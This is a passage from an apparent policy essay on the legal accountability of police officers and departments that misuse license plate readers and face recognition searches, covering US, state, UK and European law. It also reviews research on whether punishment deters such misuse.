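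Prosecutors charged Van Buren under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law. It punishes people who access a computer without authorization or who "exceed authorized access", which the Act defines as using permitted access to obtain information that the user "is not entitled so to obtain". Van Buren knew from his training that the department banned personal searches. A jury convicted him, and the judge sentenced him to 18 months in prison. The Supreme Court reversed the conviction by six votes to three.

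Justice Amy Coney Barrett's majority opinion rests largely on the word "so". The government read the phrase to cover information that the user wasn't entitled to get in those circumstances, which would include any limit an employer had set on the purpose of a search. Barrett held that "so" refers only to what the definition has already mentioned, using a computer that the person may access. An employee who opens a folder he has access to doesn't break this law, even if his reason is bad, but he does if he gets into a folder that is closed to him. She called this a "gates-up-or-down" test, and it matches the Act's rule for outsiders, who either have permission to enter a system or don't.

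The Act's history supported the same conclusion. The original 1984 version covered people who used their access for purposes that their authorization didn't extend to, but Congress later removed those words. Barrett also worried about the consequences of the government's reading. Many employers allow only business use of their computers, so an employee who read the news at work would be committing a federal crime. Liability would also depend on how an employer phrased its policy. Van Buren would be a criminal if the policy banned *using a database* for private purposes, but might not be if it banned *using information from the database* that way.

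Justice Clarence Thomas's dissent follows ordinary usage. Most people would say that a sergeant who sold a search had exceeded his authorized access, and Barrett conceded that this argument might have had force if the Act had not defined the phrase. But the majority had good reason to worry about office workers, because the government's charging policy said only that prosecution "may not be warranted" in some cases where a user had merely broken a website's terms.

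The ruling took most of the plate reader cases out of federal hacking law, because the officers had working logins and could search for any plate. That law might still cover a few cases, such as that of a former Michigan deputy who allegedly logged in after leaving the sheriff's office. The Court left open whether a written policy alone can make access unauthorized or whether it takes a technical barrier, so it's unclear whether the law covers the Akron officer whose login still worked while he was off duty after a shooting. Selling a search can still be bribery or fraud under federal law, but most of the officers weren't paid. After the ruling, the privacy group EPIC, which had filed a brief in the case, called for enforceable rules against improper access to personal data in *Supreme Court Rules Officer’s Improper Access to License Plate Record* (2021).

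### State charges

The 2026 prosecutions rely on state law, which is often broader than the federal Act. The Sharonville lieutenant in Ohio faces one count of unauthorized use of computer property, a fifth-degree felony with a maximum of 12 months in prison, according to Gioino. Ohio's statute covers anyone who knowingly goes beyond the owner's express or implied consent in using a computer. A police department that consents only to work searches hasn't consented to a search for an acquaintance, so the purpose of a search matters. This is close to the reading that the Supreme Court rejected for the federal Act, and it raises the same worry that employees could be prosecuted for checking sports scores at work. Ohio presumably relies on prosecutors not to bring such cases.

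In North Carolina, the computer access charge against the Charlotte officer is based on a search of a plate's registration, according to WSOC-TV. Georgia has a law written for plate readers, which makes it an aggravated misdemeanor to obtain their data under false pretenses or for anything other than police work. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Cherokee sheriff’s deputy accused of misusing license plate reader database* (2026) describes a deputy who lost her job and faces one felony charge and one misdemeanor charge for allegedly searching for a co-worker's plate.

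Some charges don't depend on access. Gioino reports that Illinois charged a former Joliet lieutenant with official misconduct alongside computer tampering. Falsifying business records, one of the charges in Albany County, requires a false entry, such as an investigation that an officer invents to fill in the reason field. Typing "idk" in that field doesn't count as a false entry.

Prosecutors usually have to prove beyond a reasonable doubt what the officer was thinking. That is much easier if he searched for his ex-wife 1,000 times than if he searched for her twice. An excuse like the Idaho sheriff's, that he was testing the system, can be enough to prevent charges. Stalking can be even harder to prove where the law requires that the victim was afraid, because she may not have known that she was being tracked.

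A former Jacksonville, Florida, officer was sentenced to 60 days in jail after pleading guilty to two counts, according to the State Attorney's Office for the Fourth Judicial Circuit's *Former Officer Sentenced to 60 Days in Jail for Unauthorized Access* (2024). Another police agency had reported him, and the sheriff's office assigned an investigator in January 2024. He was sentenced less than five months later, in June. Employers and prosecutors can also act together. In the Florida Keys, a sheriff fired a deputy and arrested him on a felony charge on the same day. Goodhue reports that the deputy had allegedly looked up an actress he met while working security on a television set, then pulled her over to flirt with her.

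### Virginia's two laws

Virginia has separate offenses for misusing plate readers and face searches. Under the Code of Virginia's *Use of automatic license plate recognition systems by law-enforcement agencies*, anyone who "willfully and intentionally" searches for a purpose not on the statute's list commits a Class 1 misdemeanor, punishable by up to 12 months in jail. The list covers criminal investigations based on reasonable suspicion, missing people, human trafficking, and alerts about wanted people or stolen cars and plates. A prosecutor therefore doesn't need to argue about whether the officer was authorized to search, but does have to show that the search had none of these purposes and that the officer meant to do it. The same offense covers passing the data to someone who shouldn't have it, as the San Jose officer did for his cousin.

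The law on face searches was stricter. The Code of Virginia's *Facial recognition technology; authorized uses*, which applied to the State Police, listed 14 permitted uses. An operator who searched for any other reason, or who broke the department's policy in any way, committed a Class 3 misdemeanor, punishable by a fine of up to $500, and had to retrain before running another search. A second breach was a Class 1 misdemeanor, and the department had to fire the operator. Local and campus police had the same rules.

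Unlike the plate reader law, this one didn't mention willfulness. As written, it could have made criminals of both an operator who misread a policy and one who looked up a girlfriend, though a court might have required some proof of intent. Making a careless breach a crime seems excessive, and it gives operators a strong reason to hide honest mistakes.

The legislature created the offense in 2022 with an expiry date, and it lapsed on July 1, 2026. The Code of Virginia's *Facial recognition technology; approval; penalty* now forbids campus police departments to buy or deploy the technology unless a statute expressly allows it, but contains no penalty for the operator. If an operator managed to run a private face search today, prosecutors would have to rely on general computer crime law.

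It's hard to learn anything from the four years the offense was in force, because very few people could have committed it. According to the Virginia Department of Criminal Justice Services' *Use of Facial Recognition Technology by Virginia Law Enforcement Agencies 2025 Report* (2025), no police department in the state reported using face recognition in 2023 or 2024. When officials surveyed the departments, three of 154 said they had used it. Two hadn't reported it because they wanted to protect open investigations, and the third didn't know it had to.

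The plate reader law may change too. *Virginia Crime Commission recommends new restrictions for ALPRs* (Thompson, 2026) reports that the commission approved proposals for the 2027 session, while other lawmakers want to ban the cameras.

### The United Kingdom

British courts faced Van Buren's question two decades earlier and eventually answered it differently. The Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it an offense to knowingly access computer data without authorization. In 1997 the High Court cleared two police officers who had obtained details of cars from the national police computer for private reasons, because officers were entitled to use that computer. Two years later the House of Lords, then the highest court, rejected this reasoning in a case about an American Express employee who was allowed to open the customer accounts assigned to her but had opened others to help a fraud. The Lords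 held that permission to see some accounts wasn't permission to see others of the same kind, even if the system let her open them. Prosecutors have since used the Act successfully against police officers with valid logins who searched for private reasons.

The Data Protection Act 2018 adds a second offense, which covers any employee who knowingly or recklessly obtains personal data without the consent of the organization that controls it. An employee who goes beyond that consent for private reasons commits the offense even if his login gives him access to the data. The penalty is only a fine, but the offense applies to employees well beyond the police. In 2022 a former health adviser at a hospital trust in Warwickshire admitted reading the medical records of people he knew, and the court ordered him to pay £250 to each of 12 patients without their having to sue him.

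Here is how the main offenses compare:

| Law | What prosecutors must prove | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | The officer entered a system, or part of one, that was closed to him | Ten years in prison |
| Ohio's computer offense, as charged in Sharonville | He knowingly went beyond the owner's consent | 12 months in prison |
| Virginia's plate reader law | He willfully searched for a purpose not on the list | 12 months in jail |
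| UK Computer Misuse Act | He knew that he had no authority to see the data | Two years in prison |
| UK Data Protection Act | He knowingly or recklessly obtained data without the organization's consent | A fine |

The law with the longest sentence is the one that fits these cases worst.

### Lawsuits by the people searched

If an officer looks someone up for private reasons, that person can sue him, but US law offers few suitable claims. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets victims sue for "damage" or "loss", but it defines both in terms of harm to computers and data. Justice Barrett gave Van Buren's search as an example of misuse that causes no such harm, because it left the database unchanged.

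A better option is the Driver's Privacy Protection Act, a 1994 federal law against obtaining motor vehicle records for an improper purpose. A court can award at least $2,500 without proof of financial harm, plus legal fees. Anne Rasmusson, a former police officer in Minnesota, learned that more than 100 officers had looked up her driver's license record, and she settled with their employers for over $1 million in total. Her case was exceptional because it involved so many agencies. A woman stalked by one officer, with no provable losses, might get a few thousand dollars, and the officer may have little money to pay it.

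The Act covers records from state motor vehicle departments, which include a driver's name, photo and address. Plate reader records come from roadside cameras, so the Act probably doesn't cover them. An officer who looked up a stranger's address could owe her $2,500, while one who used plate readers to track her for months might owe nothing under the Act. Some states have filled this gap. California lets people sue over misuse of plate reader data if they can show that it harmed them, with the same $2,500 minimum. Constitutional claims are uncertain because courts are still working out when looking up plate reader data counts as a search under the Constitution.

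A plaintiff in federal court must also have a concrete injury to have standing. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people with false terrorism alerts in their credit files couldn't sue if the company had never sent the files to anyone. A woman whose movements an officer looked up has a stronger case, because courts have long treated prying into private life as an injury. But she has to show that he looked them up and had no proper reason to. The federal appeals court for Minnesota and its neighbors let some driver-record suits go ahead based on suspicious patterns, such as late-night searches by several agencies. It also ruled that the four-year deadline for suing runs from the date of the search, even if the victim didn't know about it.

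Most victims probably never find out. According to ClickOrlando (2025), the Orange City woman suspected her boyfriend because he kept showing her videos of her car driving through intersections. Few officers are that careless, and departments that discover a private search don't always tell the person. The woman in Stow, Massachusetts, found out only because the logs were public.

A woman in Virginia couldn't have found out that way. The state's plate reader law exempts audit logs from public records requests and requires departments to delete them after two years unless they are part of a case. Federal law gives her twice that long to sue over misuse of her driver's record. The Virginia law doesn't require anyone to notify her. She could subpoena the log if she had already filed a lawsuit, but without the log she is unlikely to know that she has anything to sue over. Departments do have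 to publish how many cases of unauthorized use they identify each year, but with personal details removed, so she couldn't tell whether any of them involved her.

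## Does punishing individuals reduce misuse?

Firing an officer who used his department's cameras to track his ex-wife ends his access to them. Supporters of punishment also expect it to discourage other officers from similar misuse (general deterrence) and the offender from doing it again (specific deterrence). Researchers have studied both effects, but rarely with face searches or license plate readers.

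### The deterrence argument

The argument depends on four premises about an officer who is tempted to run a private search:

1. He thinks about the consequences before he acts.
2. He believes that someone is likely to notice.
3. He knows what the penalty would be, from the rules or from what happened to other officers.
4. He wants to avoid the penalty more than he wants the information.

Police officers should be easier to deter than most people because they have so much to lose. Schanzenbach (2022), in *Policing the Police*, found that policing is secure and well paid, and that few officers leave before retirement age. But the joke reasons for searches in Flock's logs suggest that some officers don't expect anyone to check. Hearing about colleagues' cases may also reassure them. Schanzenbach writes that internal discipline rarely ends in significant sanctions, and cites a review finding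 that Philadelphia upheld fewer than 2% of excessive-force complaints. A search made for private reasons is easier to prove than excessive force because it is logged, but someone has to check the log.

### Certainty, severity and speed

Tyler (2024) concludes from the research that the certainty of punishment matters most for deterrence, followed by its speed and then its severity. Nagin argues more specifically in *Deterrence* that most of the effect comes from the certainty of being caught, whatever happens to the offender afterwards.

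In Nagin's view, making a long sentence longer adds little deterrence, while a short jail term can have a real effect if it is nearly certain. In Florida, punishment becomes much harsher when an offender turns 18, yet a careful study Nagin describes found almost no drop in offending at that age. California's "three strikes" law had a larger effect. People with two strikes, who faced 25 years or more in prison for a third, had arrest rates about 20% lower than similar people with one. In one experiment, the imminent threat of a brief jail term got people to pay overdue court fines.

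Nagin suggests that apprehension matters so much because it has consequences of its own, such as the disapproval of family and friends. These could be especially severe for searches made for private reasons. If an officer has been tracking his wife's car, his secret may come out as soon as a supervisor asks about the searches, whether the penalty is a two-day suspension or dismissal.

Arithmetic also shows why a harsh rule can be a weak threat. Abramovaite, Bandyopadhyay and colleagues, in *Classical deterrence theory revisited*, extend the economist Gary Becker's model of crime to include speed. In their version, the expected penalty is

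p × δ × S

where p is the chance of detection, S is what the penalty costs the offender, and δ is a number below 1 that shrinks as the penalty moves further into the future. Suppose dismissal would cost an officer $300,000 in lost pay and pension, a ten-day suspension would cost him $4,000, and δ is close enough to 1 to ignore. A random 1% sample with fallible reviewers, as in the earlier calculation, has a 0.2% chance of exposing a single private search.

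| Rule | Chance of detection | Cost to the officer | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspension, random sample | 0.2% | $4,000 | $8 |
| Dismissal, random sample | 0.2% | $300,000 | $600 |
| Suspension, checks that catch half of private searches | 50% | $4,000 | $2,000 |

With only a 0.2% chance of detection, a penalty would have to cost the officer $1 million to match the $2,000 in the last row. Dismissal is the harshest penalty an employer can impose, so a department that already fires every misuser can strengthen its threat only by catching more of them. In the formula, doubling the penalty has the same effect as doubling the chance of detection, but the reviews suggest that people care more about detection.

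Deterrence depends on how likely officers think they are to be caught, which may be far from the actual likelihood. A department that quietly starts checking its logs will catch people, but it won't deter anyone until officers hear about the checks.

These results come mostly from ordinary crime, and searches made for personal reasons may be different. Abramovaite and colleagues compared 41 police areas in England and Wales from 1994 to 2008. Where police solved more crimes, burglary and theft fell, but violence didn't. Longer sentences were associated with less burglary only, and faster justice with less theft only. They suggest that one reason may be that thieves and violent offenders have different motives. An officer who looks up a celebrity out of curiosity may weigh the risk as a thief would, but one who looks up an ex-girlfriend 17 times a day may be more like the violent offenders,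 who didn't seem to be affected by more solved crimes, longer sentences or faster justice.

There is little evidence on whether faster punishment deters people more. Dušek and Traxler (2024), in *Swiftness and Delay of Punishment*, studied speed cameras in a town near Prague, where a backlog delayed some tickets by as long as three months. Later they had the town's software process tickets in random order, so that some went out within four days and others after several weeks. Getting a ticket cut a driver's likelihood of speeding by 34% to 44%, with no detectable difference between quick and late tickets. The crime scholars they had surveyed expected the delay to matter.

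Drivers who were ticketed quickly still slowed down sooner, and the same benefit applies to police searches. Even if being questioned promptly by a supervisor had deterred the Sharonville lieutenant no more than being questioned late, it could have prevented most of his searches for the person he was looking up.

Punishment that is both certain and quick doesn't always work either. A Hawaiian program called HOPE tested people on probation for drugs often and punished each failure quickly but mildly, with encouraging early results. A randomized trial then tested the approach on about 1,500 people in four other places. The National Institute of Justice's *Rigorous Multi-Site Evaluation Finds HOPE Probation Model Offers No Advantage* reports that it did not reduce arrests, new convictions or revoked probation overall. Many people on probation have addictions and little to lose, so the approach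 might work better on police officers. Still, the trial is a reason not to treat "swift and certain" punishment as proven.

### The hospital warning trial

The closest controlled evidence comes from a hospital. Hospital staff, like police officers, can look up records about people they know, and some do so for private reasons.

*Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees' Unauthorized Access* (Jiang, Culbertson and Bai, 2022) reports a study at a large academic medical center from January to July 2018. The center's monitoring system flagged 444 employees who had opened, without permission, the record of a patient they weren't treating. About half received an email that night saying that the hospital had identified them as opening a record without a known work-related purpose, and that unauthorized access was a privacy violation. The others received no email, and the researchers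 then counted how many employees opened a record without authorization again.

| | Warned that night | Not warned |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | 219 | 225 |
| Employees who did it again | 4 (2%) | 90 (40%) |
| Further improper accesses | 4 | 326 |
| Further accesses to the same patient's record | 4 | 313 |

The hospital disciplined nobody until the trial ended, so the email worked without any immediate penalty. It told employees that someone had noticed and was watching. They could guess that worse might follow, and some may have learned from the email that they had broken a rule. The trial can't show how much of the effect came from fear of punishment and how much from being reminded of the rule.

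It isn't clear how comparable the two groups were to begin with. The paper is labeled a nonrandomized trial, but its methods section says that the warned employees were "randomly selected", and the study's registry entry on MedPath, *The Effectiveness of Email Alerting on Reducing Employees' Unauthorized Access*, also describes it as randomized. The paper doesn't compare the groups' jobs or earlier behavior. If the hospital chose whom to warn systematically, that could explain part of the gap, though only a very lopsided choice would produce 2% against 40%. The statistics section also describes a comparison of Medicaid costs at different kinds of hospital, which seems to be left over from another paper.

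There is also a commercial interest. The registry lists the lead sponsor as Protenus, which sells software for monitoring access to patient records. Protenus' *Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees’ Unauthorized Access* identifies Culbertson, one of the three researchers, as the company's chief executive and co-founder.

Even if the result is right, it doesn't show whether warnings prevent first offenses, because everyone in the trial had already opened a record improperly. The trial also counted only the accesses that the system flagged, so a warned nurse who asked a colleague to look instead would have counted as a success.

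Part of the result should apply to police. Nearly all the repeat accesses were to the same patient's record, and many officers likewise searched the same plate repeatedly, so an early warning seems well suited to them. But the hospital could tell who was treating a patient, and a police department has no equivalent record of who may look up a car. It would have to infer this from case files, so more of its warnings would go to honest detectives. An officer is also armed and may be stalking the person he searches for. A warning email could prompt him to destroy evidence or confront her, so if an officer's searches suggest stalking, the department should investigate before warning him.

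The trial is even less relevant to face search errors or chatbots. A detective who trusts a wrong match hasn't opened a forbidden record, so nothing in the log would trigger an email.

### What happens after police discipline

Studies of police discipline have reached conflicting results. In *Does Discipline Decrease Police Misconduct?*, Rozema and Schanzenbach (2023) found that Chicago officers' misconduct fell after the authorities upheld a civilian's allegation against them. The decline wasn't simply due to officers moving to desk jobs or stopping police work. They think it was partly due to officers' concern about promotion, salary and good assignments.

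*The Impact of Internal Oversight on Arrest and Use of Force* (Mikdash, 2023) found no such effect in another large US city, where officers used force and made arrests about as often after a complaint as before, even if the department upheld the complaint and suspended them. Dispatchers there send the nearest officer to each 911 call, so officers can't avoid trouble by picking easy calls. The data can't rule out a drop in the use of force of less than 25%. Most of the complaints were internal ones about matters such as gossiping or inattention, and only 1% of the upheld ones concerned excessive force. Counseling an officer for gossiping is unlikely to make him less violent, so the study is a weak test of whether punishing one kind of misconduct reduces that same kind.

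The most discouraging result comes from a police department in the northeastern United States. Harris and Worden (2014), in *The Effect of Sanctions on Police Misconduct*, followed officers who had at least one upheld complaint. Those given more severe sanctions were more likely to have another complaint upheld than those given none. Departments presumably punish their worst officers hardest, which could produce this pattern even if punishment did no harm. But Harris and Worden think the most plausible explanation is that officers saw the system as unjust and behaved worse because of it.

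Officers have some reason to think discipline is unfair. The National Institute of Justice's *New Perspectives in Policing* describes cases that take months or years, and reports that officers and unions generally consider discipline arbitrary. *Black police officers disciplined disproportionately* (2020) reports research by Sheryl Walter and colleagues on racial disparities in how departments record misconduct. Penalties for searching license plates for private reasons have also been uneven, ranging from a two-day suspension to dismissal. A published scale of penalties would help make them more consistent.

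Discipline can only deter other officers if they learn about it. New York kept police disciplinary records secret until 2020, when the state repealed the law known as section 50-a. *This Is What Transparency Looks Like* (Nahra, 2025) compared misconduct in New York City before and after the repeal and found no reduction, although newspapers covered misconduct more. Officers may have learned from the records that they face little punishment. In a 2020 protest case that Nahra describes, the civilian review board upheld most of the claims, but only one officer received a formal penalty, the loss of ten vacation days. The repeal also came during the pandemic and mass protests against the police, which makes comparisons over time difficult.

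Results from Chicago were more encouraging. Complaints against police fell by 37% to 60% after a 2014 court ruling opened complaint records to the public, according to *The Relationship between Officer Misconduct and Conviction-less Arrests* (Ba, Rim and Rivera, 2024). Arrests that ended without charges or in an acquittal also fell, most among officers with no recent complaints and least among those with many. Officers with many complaints showed signs of withdrawing from police work, which would reduce complaints without improving anyone's judgement. If misuse of search tools follows the same pattern, publicity will mainly restrain the officers who were least likely to misuse them.

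Dismissing an officer can prevent misuse even if it deters nobody, because he loses his access. But one study in the Invisible Institute's *Academic work citing CPDP*, a collection of research using Chicago police data, concludes that removing the officers whom a model flags as risky would probably not reduce citizen complaints much. Transferring them could be worse. PBS's *Study finds misconduct spreads among police officers like contagion* describes evidence that a transferred officer can pass bad habits on to new colleagues. A department can close an officer's search tool account without moving him, although he may still ask someone else to search.

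### Temptation and the workplace

People may not weigh the consequences before committing a good deal of misconduct. In *Bad Apples, Bad Cases, and Bad Barrels*, Kish-Gephart and colleagues (2010) combined more than 30 years of research on unethical choices at work and sorted the causes into the person, the particular decision and the organization. All three mattered, and they concluded that unethical choices usually have several causes at once. *The who, when, and where of unethical choices*, an earlier version of the analysis, links personal traits such as being less manipulative and more satisfied with one's job to fewer unethical choices.

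Kish-Gephart and colleagues also expected these factors to predict people's intentions better than their behavior, but several predicted behavior better. If people first decided to misbehave and then carried out the decision, their intentions should be easier to predict. The researchers therefore suggest that some unethical behavior is closer to an impulse than to a calculation.

An officer alone in his patrol car after a breakup may look up his former partner without thinking about dismissal until afterwards. He is much less likely to have overlooked that risk by his hundredth search, after months to think about it. A penalty could therefore do little to prevent his first search and still prevent most of the later ones, if something reminds him of it in between.

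The findings on organizations weaken the case for relying on punishment, but they don't excuse the officer. If misuse has several causes, changing any one of them might prevent it, and the officer's own judgement is one of them. The meta-analysis covers many kinds of work and misconduct, though, so it doesn't show how much plate reader misuse is due to the officer and how much to the department.

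### Reporting and honest mistakes

Severe penalties could also make misuse harder to detect. An officer who hears a colleague joke about tracking his girlfriend's car may report him if he expects the colleague to be suspended, but keep quiet if he expects the colleague to lose his pension. The *Chicago Police Department Disciplinary Assessment* (2014) notes public concern about a "code of silence" among officers, although it's hard to know how much harsh penalties contribute to it.

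This objection is weak if only the expected penalty matters. For the officer in the earlier example, dismissal is a penalty 75 times as large as suspension, so the harsher rule has the higher expected penalty unless it cuts the chance of detection to a seventy-fifth of what it was. The objection is much stronger if people respond mainly to the chance of detection, as the research suggests. It is stronger still from the viewpoint of the person the officer is tracking, because a colleague's silence lets the tracking continue.

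Software that flags repeated searches makes a department less dependent on colleagues to report misuse. It doesn't help much with a borrowed login or a location passed on by phone, and colleagues may be the only people who know about those. A department could keep dismissal for the worst cases and promise lighter treatment to people who come forward early. That leniency would have to be limited, since few people would want a confession to excuse 16 months of searches like the Sharonville lieutenant's.

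Fear of punishment does more damage when the misuse is an honest mistake. A detective who arrests the wrong person is often the first to realize it, and she knows which steps misled her. The detective in Porcha Woodruff's case spoke up promptly. If any breach is grounds for dismissal, the next detective has a reason to say nothing, and an innocent person could stay in jail longer.

Aviation and medicine have developed an approach called "just culture", in which staff can report honest mistakes without punishment, but reckless and deliberate acts still have consequences. In US aviation, a pilot who promptly reports an accidental violation can generally avoid a penalty. The police equivalent would be to protect a detective who reports a false match and explains what she relied on.

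Critics can fairly reply that this may excuse too much. Almost anyone who misuses a system can offer an innocent explanation, such as the Idaho sheriff's claim that he was testing it. Carelessness is even easier to present as an honest error, because it often is one. A person who spent a night in jail may also think that somebody should be held responsible, whether or not that prevents another arrest.

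Limiting the protection would deal with much of this. The protection could cover only mistakes that the officer reports before anyone else finds them, without covering repeated mistakes or cases where the officer leaves known evidence out of a warrant application. The department would also have to use the reports to find out what went wrong, because forgiving a detective does not by itself prevent the next false arrest.

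### Which kinds of misuse discipline can reduce

Discipline is most likely to reduce deliberate misuse, especially repeated searches for the same person, because the officer knows the rule, the log can prove the breach, and he has a career to protect. The penalty matters less than whether officers believe somebody reads the logs. Curious and mildly jealous officers will probably stop after a quick question from a supervisor. An obsessed officer may not, and in his case the main benefit comes from cutting off his access and, if necessary, arresting him.

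Discipline should also work on unapproved use in principle, since an officer who borrows a banned tool to solve a burglary is thinking about his job. But his department may praise him for the arrest. The fire marshal who supplied the Clearview search in the Columbia case congratulated the detective afterwards. If officers care about promotion, as Rozema and Schanzenbach suggest, then a department that rewards the result and ignores the method gives them a reason to do it again. Searches are also hard to detect when they are on a personal phone or in another agency's log. A rule against unapproved tools will have little effect unless supervisors ask how a suspect's name came up and object if it came from a banned tool.

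The threat of punishment does least to prevent careless reliance on AI tools. A detective who believes a false match doesn't think she is taking a risk, so she has no reason to consider the penalty. Chicago's fall in arrests without convictions suggests that outside scrutiny can make officers more careful, but some may just have made fewer arrests.

Discipline can influence whether a detective checks an alibi or looks for evidence beyond a facial recognition match, if the department has told her exactly which checks to make. The department should then penalize the skipped check, not the wrongful arrest. Otherwise, if two detectives skip the same checks, the one who happens to have the right suspect gets credit for solving the case and the other gets a reprimand, which doesn't teach officers to do the checks.

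## When does the institution answer for what its employees did?

A police department can reprimand a detective who skipped a check, but few departments will hold themselves accountable. Outsiders have to do that, mainly privacy regulators in Europe and civil courts in the United States, and they apply very different tests.

### Sweden's police and Clearview AI

Between autumn 2019 and March 3, 2020, a small number of Swedish police employees tried Clearview's face search app without asking their managers, according to *Beslut efter tillsyn enligt brottsdatalagen* (2021), a decision by Sweden's privacy regulator, IMY. Six worked in the national operations department, and five of those used the app on real cases, for example to identify victims of suspected child sexual abuse and unknown people in organized crime investigations. Employees in the southern region used it in child abuse investigations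 and tested it on pictures from an internal intelligence portal. The decision doesn't suggest that anyone used the app for personal reasons.

IMY learned about the searches from press reports in February 2020. A year later it found that the police authority, which employs all of Sweden's police, had broken the country's Criminal Data Act in three ways:

- It hadn't taken adequate organizational measures to ensure, and be able to show, that its handling of personal data was legal.
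- It had processed biometric data without showing that this was absolutely necessary.
- It hadn't assessed the privacy risks before the searches began.

The regulator fined the police 2.5 million kronor (about €250,000) out of a possible 10 million. It also ordered them, by September 15, 2021, to train staff so that the whole organization knew the rules, notify the people whose photos employees had uploaded (where confidentiality rules allowed), and do what they could to get the photos deleted from Clearview.

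The Swedish police objected that they had neither supplied nor approved the Clearview app. IMY, Sweden's privacy regulator, replied that the employees had used it to do their work, mostly in ongoing criminal investigations, so the police authority was responsible for the searches. IMY couldn't establish whether anyone had been harmed, but under Swedish law a risk of harm is enough for a fine. The police did not know what Clearview had done with the photos, and IMY treated that as an aggravating factor.

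The police appealed only against the fine. They pointed to their data protection guidelines, a compulsory course in information security, and a rule that staff could use only employer-issued phones and tablets at work, with discipline for breaches. A few people out of about 33,000 had broken these rules, and the police argued that no employer could get every employee to do everything right.

The administrative court in Stockholm rejected the appeal (Förvaltningsrätten i Stockholm, 2021). It accepted that the police had taken measures, but held that adopting a guideline isn't enough, because a measure must also be suitable and have an effect. The guidelines did not specifically cover biometric data or face recognition, and for photographs they referred staff to two laws that Sweden had since repealed. The police were also rewriting their training to state that nobody may use an outside app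 without a prior legal assessment, which the court took as a sign that the old training had been inadequate.

That last inference seems unwise, because an employer that improves its training after an incident shouldn't have to worry that a court will treat the improvement as an admission of fault. US federal courts generally don't let a plaintiff use later repairs to prove negligence, partly for this reason. The guidelines themselves gave the court a better argument, since a detective who read them wouldn't have learned whether he could put a suspect's face into an app.

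The finding on the missing risk assessment is also harsh. The police said they couldn't have assessed an app they didn't know about, and the court replied that the law contains no exception for this. In practice, an institution can comply only by preventing unapproved use or by getting employees to ask first. Taken alone, this finding would make the institution liable for almost any use of an unapproved tool. The finding on organizational measures is less strict. A police force with a clear rule on face recognition, training that covered it and some way of checking might have avoided that finding even if an employee had broken the rule.

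At the end of 2022, according to IMY's *Årsredovisning 2022*, the regulator was still waiting to hear whether the Supreme Administrative Court would grant leave to appeal in the case. That year IMY also fined Swedish Customs 300,000 kronor because employees had used a photo app on their work phones that stored the pictures in a Google cloud service. No face search was involved, so IMY evidently holds employers responsible for unapproved apps in general.

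### Finland and Canada

Finland had a very similar case with a milder outcome. In early 2020, a National Bureau of Investigation unit that works against child sexual abuse tried Clearview to identify possible victims. Aphaia, a data protection consultancy, reports that the unit decided to do so on its own and that the National Police Board, which is legally responsible for the data, didn't know. The bureau discovered the problem on April 8, 2021, and the board reported it to the data protection ombudsman the next day, according to the Finnish Ministry of Social Affairs and Health's *Testing of facial recognition software by NBI reported to Data Protection Ombudsman*.

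EDPB's *Finnish SA* (2021) reports that the board received a formal reprimand in September 2021. The deputy ombudsman's reasoning resembled IMY's. According to Digital Watch's *Finnish police denounced for illegal processing of data using Clearview AI software*, the board's measures hadn't prevented the unlawful searches. The sanction was lighter more likely because Finland's Data Protection Act didn't allow fines against state authorities than because the board came forward itself, whereas the Swedish inquiry started with journalists. EU law lets each country decide whether regulators can fine public bodies, so a police force in one country can be fined for a mistake that would not lead to a fine in another.

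Canada's federal privacy commissioner had even less power and could only make recommendations. In June 2021, the commissioner found that the Royal Canadian Mounted Police had broken the Privacy Act by collecting personal information from Clearview. The force, which had at first wrongly denied using Clearview's software, disputed the finding. It argued that the Act didn't require it to check whether a private company had gathered its data legally, but it agreed to follow the recommendations.

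All three regulators held the institution responsible and left any discipline to the employer. None of the cases was about searches for private purposes, which European law treats somewhat differently. According to guidelines from the European Data Protection Board, which coordinates national regulators, an employee who takes data for his own purposes becomes legally responsible for that use, but his employer must still have adequate safeguards against it. An officer in Europe who tracked his ex-wife would therefore be responsible for the tracking, and his department would be responsible for any inadequate safeguards that had made it easy.

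### When a US city is liable

In the United States, people who sue over a wrongful arrest mostly rely on Section 1983, a federal statute that lets them claim damages from anyone who violates their constitutional rights while exercising government power. In *Monell v. Department of Social Services* (1978), the Supreme Court allowed them to sue cities under it as well, but held that a city isn't liable merely because it employs the wrongdoer. The statute covers those who subject someone to a violation or cause it, and the Court decided that a city causes a violation only through its own policy or custom.

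A plaintiff can show in several ways that a city is responsible for an employee's constitutional violation. The city may have a written rule that requires the unconstitutional act. An official with final authority over the matter may have ordered it. Employees may have done it so often and so openly that it has become custom. Or the city may have failed to train its staff, though *City of Canton v. Harris* (1989) requires that the failure amount to deliberate indifference to people's rights, which is much more than negligence. The city's leaders must have known, or it must have been obvious, that the lack of training would lead to violations.

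*Connick v. Thompson* (2011) shows how demanding the test is. Prosecutors in New Orleans hid a lab report from a man who then spent 18 years in prison, 14 of them on death row. A jury awarded him $14 million against the district attorney's office. In the ten years before his trial, courts had overturned four convictions because the same office had withheld evidence. The Supreme Court reversed the award 5–4, holding that those cases had not put the office on notice because none involved the same type of evidence.

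Robert Williams's lawsuit against Detroit, its police chief and a detective would have been a good test of these rules for face searches, but the parties settled in June 2024, so no judge ruled on whether the city was liable. According to the ACLU, whose lawyers represented him, Detroit had no policy on face recognition when police ran the search that led to his arrest, and hadn't trained officers on its dangers. Gathering evidence for a claim like this takes a long time. The docket kept by the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse shows that Williams sued in April 2021 and had to ask the court to order the city to hand over evidence, which the court did in June 2022. A year later, his lawyers sought sanctions, saying the city had sent a witness who wasn't prepared to testify on its behalf.

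Before Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff, they had made at least two other arrests based on a false facial recognition match and a photo lineup. Those cases resemble hers more closely than the four earlier New Orleans cases resembled the one involving the hidden lab report. Still, the city could have argued that two arrests in three and a half years aren't a pattern. Woodruff's claim against the detective failed because the judge found that the detective hadn't violated her rights. That finding would probably have defeated a claim against Detroit too, because the Supreme Court held in *City of Los Angeles v. Heller* (1986) that a city generally isn't liable if the officer didn't violate the plaintiff's rights.

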